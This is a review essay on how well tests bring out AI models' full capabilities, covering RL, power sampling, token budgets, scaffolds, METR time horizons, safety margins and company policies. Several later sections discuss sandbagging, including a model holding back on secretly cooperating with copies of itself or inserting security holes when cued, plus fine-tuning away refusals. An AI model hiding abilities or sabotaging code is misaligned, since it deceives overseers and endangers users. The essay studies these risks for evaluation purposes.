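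In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a model that can search a small collection of articles. Some of their questions require two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first find out who directed the film. Repeating attempts limited to one search cannot replace the second search, so the researchers allowed up to five searches in each of 64 attempts. The table shows how many of 100 such questions each version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered at least once.

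| Model | Questions answered | Gained from the base model | Lost from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77 | – | – |
| After RL | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| After SFT on the same 200 problems | 73 | 3 | 7 |

The RL model did slightly worse than the original on a single attempt but overtook it as attempts increased, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the model could do. The evidence for this is weak because only six questions changed, with five gained and one lost. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 22% of the time. On maths problems, which the training did not cover, the RL model gained three and lost three. The five gained questions may also have been within the original model's reach, since its chance of success per attempt could be as high as 4.6% even after 64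 failures. Zhai and colleagues explain the result by saying that RL gave more weight to strategies the model already used sometimes.

The contrast between RL and SFT is stronger. The RL model answered nine questions that the SFT model never did, while the SFT model answered only one that the RL model never did. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. SFT used correct demonstrations, yet it made the model's searches much less varied, averaging 15 different search sequences per question instead of 40. Treating the SFT model's pass@64 as the ceiling would have placed the ceiling below what the untrained model could do.

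Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained models in three rounds. In each round, they sampled up to 256 answers per training problem to find problems the model could barely solve or could not solve at all. They fine-tuned it on a teacher model's worked solutions to a few dozen of these, then ran RL on problems of suitable difficulty. Pass@256, averaged over five models and three maths tests, rose by 9.8 points, compared with a 0.5-point drop under ordinary RL. The table gives pass@256 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

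| Model | Before training | Ordinary RL | With curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 27% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 47% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 37% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 53% | 37% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 17% | 13% | 20% |

Random guessing would score about 23% here, and two of the five models started at or below that level. One of the two is a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on a larger model's worked solutions, and it should have done far better. Something in the test conditions, such as a limit on answer length, probably lowered its score. If so, some of the later gains may come from adapting to the test.

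Cai and colleagues also report that 226 of 538 problems unsolved before training became solvable. The total number of unsolved problems fell to 350, so 38 previously solvable problems must have become unsolved. The count of 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training is also hard to reconcile with the model's percentage scores, which imply about 53.

Guessing is a less likely explanation for the gains on the larger MATH500 test, where Llama rose from 74% to 88%. These gains show that training on 60 to 103 worked solutions per model, followed by RL, can raise pass@256 above the base model's. But the teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, and the comparison didn't include a model trained on them without RL. The results therefore don't show that RL alone can exceed the limit, or that the extra ability was latent.

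Ordinary RL raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three tests, including by 24 points on AIME 2025, but lowered Llama's on all three. The crossover that Yue and colleagues described is therefore common but not universal. A base model's pass@k describes what it can produce within k attempts. Using it to predict the result of further training also requires knowing the model, the rewards and any extra data used in training.

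### Better sampling from the same weights

Another way to test whether RL's gains were already present in the base model is to try to get them without training. Karan and Du proposed a method for this called power sampling in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). It raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power such as 4, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This makes probable answers more probable and nearly eliminates improbable ones.

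This differs from the usual way of making a model less random, which sharpens the probabilities of each token separately. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 40% and leads to one clear solution. The second has a probability of 60% and splits evenly among six muddled solutions, each with an overall probability of 10%. Raising only the openings' probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing increases the second opening's probability from 60% to 84%. Doing the same with the probabilities of whole answers gives the clear solution about 98%, because 0.4⁴ is much larger than six times 0.1⁴.

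Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method approximates these probabilities. It starts with one answer, picks a point in it, and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours answers with a higher overall probability. After many repetitions, it returns a single answer. It uses no answer key, checker or training. *Reasoning with Sampling* reports single-answer scores about equal to, and sometimes better than, those of an RL-trained model.

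Later versions choose more carefully where to rewrite. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrite mostly where the model is uncertain about the next token. Their method was up to 12.6 times faster than the original and matched or beat its scores in many of their tests. With it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 75.8% on MATH500. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) also reports that a better sampler gets better reasoning from the same model. A score under one sampler is therefore not an upper bound, even for the same weights, question and number of submitted answers.

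In one way, these results are better evidence of latent ability than a high pass@k, because the user gets a right answer without having to recognise it. The method uses no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from the model. On MATH500, though, some of the improvement in Qwen's maths models may come from memorised solutions, since those models had probably seen some of the test questions.

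The newest comparison, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), found much smaller gains when it applied Karan and Du's method, power sampling, to three base models. On MATH500, power sampling scored 2.35 to 3.50 points above ordinary sampling but about 8 to 12 points below RL. It solved two problems that ordinary sampling missed but missed ten that ordinary sampling solved, so sharpening also lost some answers that a more varied sampler could find. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 9.6% to 13.8% on the 2025 problems, but always choosing the most probable token gave 13.3%.

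The paper limits its conclusion to the settings and answer lengths it tested, and a better sampler might close more of the gap. But power sampling can only amplify existing differences between the probabilities the model assigns. If a wrong answer has a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 100% cuts the right one to about 16%. An RL reward or an outside checker can still favour the right answer, as long as the model sometimes produces it.

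## Later discoveries about models already in use

Power sampling gets better answers from unchanged weights. Commercial models have also scored higher after release, without retraining, when someone used more computation on each task or built a better procedure around the model. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% on buffer overflows was an early case. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements made after a model's initial training and estimated that most raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. The newer evidence comes mainly from agents, models that work through a task in many steps by running commands, reading the results and trying again.

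### Raising the token limit

Every step an agent takes uses tokens, so evaluators usually limit the total for each attempt. Until late 2025 the limit seldom affected scores much, because models lost track of long tasks and wasted most of the extra tokens. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular then tested newer and older models on hacking tasks with limits 10 to 50 times higher than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and its software condensed the earlier history so that a long run didn't exceed the amount of text a model can read at once.

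AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 to 50 million. These runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the token limit doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

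In July 2026, AISI published a study extending the work to software, mathematics, academic questions and health. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the study, covers six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and includes earlier results on hacking tasks. All six models used the same simple scaffold. The researchers raised the token limit, condensed long histories and let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. They also recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score. A single long run therefore gives the score at every smaller budget, and plotting these scores produces a capability curve.

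AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the gain was about 22% with up to 5 million tokens. These are probably relative increases, since McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only about 12 percentage points on the exam over a wider range of budgets. A relative increase of 25% would, for example, take a score from 48% to 60%.

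How much a published score understates a model's ability depends on the budget its evaluators used. The table gives the average gain from exceeding the largest budget common in published tests.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
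| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small software gains here are compatible with AISI's 25%, because the largest token budgets in published tests are already enough to capture most of it. A tester who stopped at 1 million tokens would still miss it. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly between models.

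The scoring method also makes these curves look favourable. An attempt counts as successful if any of its submissions is right, so a curve can never fall. In half of the runs, the software also told the model after each submission whether it was correct. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback and 9.3 without it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The scores with feedback are realistic only for users who can check each submission.

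### Why a limit cuts off the longest tasks first

For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. Agents use thousands of tokens for tasks that take a person a minute and millions for tasks that take an hour, and AISI expects them to use billions for tasks that take a week. Tasks vary a lot around this trend, which can only include tasks that some agent has solved.

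Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model can do any task that takes a person up to 25 hours, and always needs 2 million tokens for each of those hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it would succeed on every task up to 75 minutes and fail every longer one. A model that could not do tasks longer than 75 minutes, even with more tokens, would produce the same results. To tell the two models apart, the tester has to raise the limit or check whether the failed runs ran out of tokens.

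The effect appears in a real test called The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In an earlier paper on this simulation and a smaller industrial one, AISI reported that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and that it saw no plateau.

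The token limit also affects estimates of how quickly models are improving. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it should succeed at a stated rate, which AISI sets at 80%. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the trend over the past year's models was about 60% steeper. The Decoder reports a doubling time of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Anyone who extrapolated from scores at the smaller budget would therefore have underestimated both current ability and its growth.

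AISI had kept the cap of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, the models solved so many of the tasks that no horizon could be calculated. AISI acknowledged that the cap and the simple scaffold it used understated what the models could do. The 14-hour estimate probably has a related weakness, since it must depend heavily on the few longest tasks in the set.

### Curves that level off

All six models' HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens and did not improve with a larger one. AISI suggests that more computation helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

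But the models hardly used the extra budget. The software stopped an attempt when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, and at least 99.5% of HealthBench attempts ended that way. The flat curve shows that the models stopped producing new answers, so millions of tokens of further work might still have helped. Dividing the same total budget among ten separate attempts raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.78, counting a question as solved if any attempt passed a quality threshold. As with pass@k, a user would need some way to recognise the best answer. McFadyen and colleagues say the models may lack the medical knowledge, the automatic grader may fail to reward better answers, or the scaffold may not suit the task.

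On other benchmarks, the curves had not levelled off when testing stopped. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million. On The Last Ones, the oldest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high one. AISI also mentions that on the MirrorCode test, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

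More spending does not always help, even in computer security. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, rose with the budget, but extra spending and tool use brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a defensive test. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score on BOTS v1 at a lower cost than some weaker runs.

### The same Olympiad problems with a better procedure

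A curve that is flat under one procedure may rise under another. The best-documented example comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students with six problems that each require a full proof. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competition problems as soon as they appear, had each model write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the most promising one, which human graders then marked. With this best-of-32 method, GPT-5 scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%.

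Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, gave the same three models the same problems but organised the work differently:

1. The model writes a solution, following instructions to justify every step and admit any gaps.
2. It reviews and improves its own solution.
3. Using a separate prompt, a verifier checks the solution line by line and lists the errors and gaps without fixing them.
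4. An optional review removes mistaken complaints from the list.
5. The model revises the solution, which then goes back to step 3.
6. The procedure accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times, and rejects it if serious problems persist.

Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly until it produced an accepted solution. It solved five of the six problems with each of the three models. They give the score as about 85.7%, which is 36 of the competition's 42 marks. GPT-5's earlier score of 38.1% is 16 marks. The models had no web search, code or other tools, and the solving and checking prompts give general advice about rigour but no hints about the problems.

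Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the Olympiad, so they could not have memorised the solutions. GPT-5 came out afterwards, so it might have. Huang and Yang argue that any leaked solutions would have helped it equally under both procedures, but many rounds of revision might also be better at recovering a partly memorised proof. MathArena later ran the Gemini version of the procedure on a 2025 competition for university students, held after Huang and Yang released their code. It scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone. This independent result on new problems makes it unlikely that Huang and Yang had simply tuned their procedure to the Olympiad.

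Best-of-32 was therefore not a ceiling for these models. It isn't clear which part of the new procedure mattered most, because several things changed at once. Gemini can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and Huang and Yang saw it use nearly all of them on the first draft. Each later step had a new token limit, so some of the gain may come from having more tokens to spend on a single proof. Thirty-two short attempts can't replace one long attempt if none of them has room for the whole argument. The rest of the gain may come from the verifier or the instructions, but the paper does not test these separately or match the total computation of the two methods.

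### How much of the gain belongs to the model

In the Olympiad case, the models produced the mathematics, and people designed the system of drafts and checks. As with GPT-4 Turbo's new tools, who gets the credit depends on whether "the model" means the weights or the whole deployed system.

AISI faced the same question with its token budgets and said it could not measure how much the scaffold and the model each contributed. Comparing models gives a partial answer. McFadyen and colleagues used the same scaffold and limits throughout, yet newer models solved harder tasks and usually solved them more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. How well a model uses a large budget must therefore depend partly on its weights. A large budget does not make an old model equivalent to a new one, although AISI found that newer models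 did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

Measuring how much the scaffold contributed would require testing the same model in several scaffolds, but McFadyen and colleagues used only one. They deliberately kept their methods simple, so their results are lower bounds on what a more elaborate system could get from these models.

Sometimes a later success comes from a model with different weights. AISI reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT steps of Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and could not complete it. A newer version later completed both of AISI's simulations, but that doesn't show that the first version could have done it with a better procedure. The same caution applies to an article by the research organisation Epoch AI, which describes the Olympiad success of Google's Deep Think as realising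 potential already visible in models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. The prediction was good, but o3-mini itself would have to solve the problems to confirm that it had this potential.

### Tests that have become too easy

METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, chooses the scaffold separately for each model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff try options such as Claude Code, Codex or a simpler program on a small set of development tasks, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, and afterwards look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens. Using separate tasks keeps them from tailoring the scaffold to the test, but the result still only describes the model with the best scaffold they tried.

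METR's usual measure, the 50% time horizon, is an average that can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts in the same scaffold probably wouldn't help much with the tasks it always failed, but a different tool might.

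As models improve, they may solve nearly everything in a test, and their scores then give little indication of where they would start to fail. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the test set contains few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long those take a person. A better scaffold could also take the model beyond 66 hours, which is only the upper end of a statistical interval.

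Choices in the analysis also matter more at this end of the scale. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Systematic errors as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Researchers therefore know the overall trend much better than the ability of any particular model, and a developer needs to know that ability before a release.

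METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its older tasks, and in November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research and development are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The open-ended tasks test judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

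These low scores are hard to interpret as limits, because the models may lack the judgement these tasks need, or testers may not yet have a good way to bring it out. Most of the gains from larger budgets came on tasks where a program could check the result. On open-ended work, an agent has no such check to help it decide which attempt to keep or what to revise. People also have to grade the answers, so trying many budgets and scaffolds is expensive.

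## What an estimated ceiling can support in a safety claim

Developers have to decide how to release a model before anyone has settled how much it could do. Many have relied on an inability argument: the model needs only light protection because it cannot do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The argument rests on three premises:

1. The test task stands for the danger, so a model too weak for the task is also too weak to cause the harm.
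2. Elicitation got at least as much out of the model as anyone, or anything, will get out of it in use.
3. The result extrapolates from the test questions to real attacks, and from the day of the test to the rest of the model's life.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that testing directly whether a model can cause large-scale harm would itself be dangerous. Evaluators therefore nearly always use safer tasks as stand-ins, and they have to check with domain experts that those tasks are appropriate. AISI also found that a model's scores can differ greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so failure in one area doesn't show that the model would be useless in another.

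A good stand-in is a step that every route to the harm requires. If neither the model nor the attacker can do that step, the attack fails. But the attacker might hire someone to do it, or the model might find a route the testers never considered.

### Bounding people and bounding the model

To put an upper bound on what people could get out of a model, a developer can hire testers who are at least as capable as the likely attackers. The developer can check this with a fairly ordinary comparison of labour and skill. A hundred full-time specialists probably have more of both than all the lone attackers who might try. When outsiders publish a better method, the testers can repeat the test with it. This works while the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can still add protection or withdraw the model.

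A model can be dangerous even without an attacker. Suppose a company uses a model to write its software, and a cue that appears in the ordinary work but in none of the tests leads the model to start inserting security holes. Skilled testers may never reproduce that cue. The developer can instead train a copy of the model to do the dangerous task as well as possible and treat the copy's score as the worst case. This works only if a model that would hold back on the test questions also holds back on the training questions, and if doing so lowers its reward or raises its loss. Training must then stop the model from holding back on both sets of questions.

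The requirement about training questions can fail even when the developer splits the tasks at random. Suppose there are ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, and the model holds back only on the task of secretly cooperating with another copy of itself. There is a 50% chance that this task lands in the test half, so the model is never trained on it. Swapping the halves doesn't help, because training would then stop the model from holding back, but the test would no longer measure its ability on that task. The developer needs several versions of each important task in both halves.

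Another weakness of SFT is that the model learns to predict text someone else wrote, but in the test it continues its own. A model that can tell the two apart could learn to predict good answers in training and still write bad ones in the test. Trainers can make the two harder to tell apart by replacing parts of the model's own answers with human corrections at irregular points. They can also watch for a widening gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it writes them.

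A developer might argue instead that the model isn't holding back, because its scores continue the trend from earlier models and it does better on easy questions than on hard ones. Holding back on a few tasks would break these patterns, and ordinary training would discourage holding back on many, because it rewards good work. The argument is much weaker for unusual abilities. For example, nobody knows how good a model should be at fooling a probe, so a low score there wouldn't look suspicious.

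### Why SFT can fall short without deception

SFT on human demonstrations teaches a model to work as people do, which may not suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. Fine-tuning an agent on recordings of those people could teach it to check less often and so do worse. A model may also know things its demonstrators don't, such as who is behind an anonymous account with a recognisable writing style. No demonstration would show it how to use that knowledge.

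Good demonstrations of dangerous work are expensive, so a developer may have only a handful. This kind of training may not work at all for some abilities. For example, if a model gets better at a project over a month of work by learning from its own notes and results, the developer would need month-long training examples to improve that ability directly.

Average scores can hide the remaining failures. If a model holds back on one task in 1,000, fixing that would hardly change the average loss, so training gives it little weight, even though an attack might need only one success.

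### A safety margin that is too small

Suppose a developer sets the danger threshold at 50% on a test. Its testers get the model to score 38%, and its policy adds a safety margin of 10 points for anything they missed. The total is 48%, so the developer concludes that the model is below the threshold and releases it with light protection.

If the true ceiling is 15 points above the elicited score, the model can reach 53%, and the developer has released a dangerous model despite following its policy and doing the arithmetic correctly. The elicited score was 12 points below the threshold, so a hidden gap of 12 points or more would overturn the conclusion. A 15-point margin would have led the developer to apply the heavier protection.

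The margin also has to cover sampling error. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 38% has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 points either way, which leaves roughly 3 of the 10 points for weak elicitation. With 2,000 questions, the interval shrinks to about 2 points either way. The larger test would not remove the 15-point gap, because a procedure that fails to bring out an ability will fail on the additional questions too.

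The developer could base the margin on how much the same procedure misses in models with planted abilities. If it missed 12 points or more in 3 of 20 such models, the developer might put the chance of a wrong conclusion at about 15%. This assumes that real abilities are no harder to bring out than planted ones. For models already in use, later improvements in procedure have added from less than one point to more than 60, so a fixed margin of 10 points isn't justified in general.

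The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, called for using 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer, measured in scale, between a model and the danger threshold. Anthropic dropped both rules in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company explained that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. It also acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

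The buffer might have been too small anyway. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would have. Better elicitation alone could therefore use up a sixfold buffer.

### The same error in alignment research

Researchers who use an estimated ceiling to judge a training method face the same problem. If the weak supervisor scores 20% and the student 37%, the PGR is 94% against a strong ceiling of 38%, but only 52% if the model could reach 53%.

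Researchers who trust the lower ceiling might stop working on the method because it seems to have only one point left to gain, when it has 16. They would also have trouble telling good methods apart, since any method that reached 37% or 38% would look nearly perfect. A PGR above 100% would reveal the mistake, but a student that misses the same abilities as the ceiling model would not produce one.

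In both settings, an underestimated ceiling favours the people who measured it, because it makes the developer's model look safer than it is and the researchers' method look more effective than it is. The error also matters when a developer wants a model to do safety research, because the developer loses, without noticing, any work the model could do better than tests have shown. If researchers report the accuracies and the ceiling procedure beside the PGR, others can recalculate the PGR when someone finds a higher ceiling.

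### What company frameworks require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Seven of them include provisions on eliciting a model's full capabilities. The table covers six of those seven. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

| Company | Elicitation provision |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approximate what the expected attacker could extract, using the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses; fine-tune if the weights will be public |
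| Google DeepMind | Add scaffolding so that tests reflect the systems people will probably build |
| Meta | Allow for the tools a particular attacker might use; may also consider costs and other barriers |
| Microsoft | Fine-tune for the ability or optimise prompts and tools; extrapolate to the resources attackers have |
| Amazon | Run "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds |
| G42 | Use prompting, fine-tuning and tools to overcome refusals and avoid underestimates |

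The companies differ on what such tests can establish. Amazon treats the result as an outer bound. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the passage METR quotes, calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" because scaffolds and methods keep improving. The evidence on later discoveries supports OpenAI's description. A developer that accepts this view can't infer safety from the score alone, so it also needs a margin or a plan to test again.

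Anthropic's previous policy required it to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. The July 2026 version sets no elicitation procedure, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety and commits itself to publishing a risk report every three to six months. In some cases it must also get an outside review from people who know how evaluations can mislead. Leaving the procedure open avoids fixing a method that soon becomes outdated, but makes it harder for outsiders to say that a particular test fell short.

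Testers may not carry out a policy fully. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n sampling or asking the model to reason step by step. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low and began tracking such gaps.

### Rules and government practice

The European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) has the most detailed requirements. Developers that sign it must use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both underestimation and the risk of deception, including sandbagging. Their elicitation must at least match the abilities of the relevant attackers and the tools and scaffolds that users are likely to have.

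The Code also covers the resources needed for good elicitation. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including internal states and the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. They also need enough compute for long and repeated runs, and engineers to fix bugs or refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. It requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when a developer argues that its model is as safe as an earlier one, but does not specify how wide.

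The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing in August 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds and summaries of their risk assessments, but METR cites no clause in it on elicitation.

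AISI's protocol is a checklist that requires its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test questions out of the material they use to develop prompts and scaffolds. They also report methods that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI uses the experiments to estimate what attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing budgets could achieve. In *Early lessons*, AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be near the ceiling a well-motivated actor could reach.

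In the same account, AISI described a three-tier testing system. The first tier is quick automated tests that take a few days. Worrying or surprising results lead to one or two weeks of closer work, and then to several more weeks if necessary. This saves effort, but if a quick test fails to bring out an ability, the result will not look worrying, and the closer work that would find the ability may never happen. AISI lists false negatives in the lower tiers as an open question.

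### What system cards report

Developers usually describe their tests in a system card, a report published with a new model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers had reported about elicitation by November 2025. It found relevant details for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

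Even the three that reported details used different methods. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic rewrote prompts after studying failures and used versions of the model that do not refuse. OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 12 attempts at hacking puzzles. It also reported special post-training, prompts and scaffolds, but did not specify which evaluations used them. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests. For AI research tasks, it mentioned 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, each set totaling about 32 hours.

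The only extra training in this comparison is OpenAI's special post-training and the training used to produce versions that do not refuse. Training a model not to refuse can bring out abilities that refusals had blocked, but it gives much less assurance against selective sandbagging, which may never appear on the tasks used in that training. In 2025, OpenAI listed sandbagging as a research category, for which it was still developing threat models and tests, rather than as a tracked risk that triggers safeguards.

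Developers can make fewer inability claims about their newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so their release depends on safeguards in those areas. AI self-improvement is the only area where OpenAI still relies on the models being below its High threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its newer Astra model had reached Critical, the next threshold, in cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

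Anthropic reported a similar difficulty in February 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A developer that can no longer show that a model lacks a capability has to argue from its safeguards or the model's behaviour. Estimated ceilings then matter mainly for the next threshold up.

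### OpenAI's search for the worst case

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on safeguards in the same way, because anyone can train them away. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of it that a capable attacker could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong RL infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

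They first used RL to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer questions from public and internal datasets. Early tests had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they used another model, o3, to insert errors into real protocols for it to find.

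Fine-tuning had a large effect on the biology scores. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding faults in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest, and the two scored about the same on average across four outside tests.

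Cybersecurity training on 264 hacking puzzles had little effect. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried SFT on a stronger model's successful solutions, both as written and reworded by gpt-oss in case the unfamiliar style was the problem. Neither version helped. Rewording doesn't change the strategy, though, so the solutions may still have suited the stronger model better.

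Having the model choose among several possible next actions also added little, and none of these methods gained more than four points. Repeated attempts looked more promising. Wallace and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles at least once if given 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

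OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either area. Testing the fine-tuned model gives better evidence than testing the released model, because it includes training that a real attacker might do. But Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small and included no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were basic, and they did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

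In the hacking tests, the model typically failed because it wasted time on slow commands, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. A better scaffold might correct some of this and improve its results without adding any knowledge of hacking. The comparison with o3 supports the claim that gpt-oss is below the threshold only if OpenAI had elicited o3 well enough to show that o3 is below it too.

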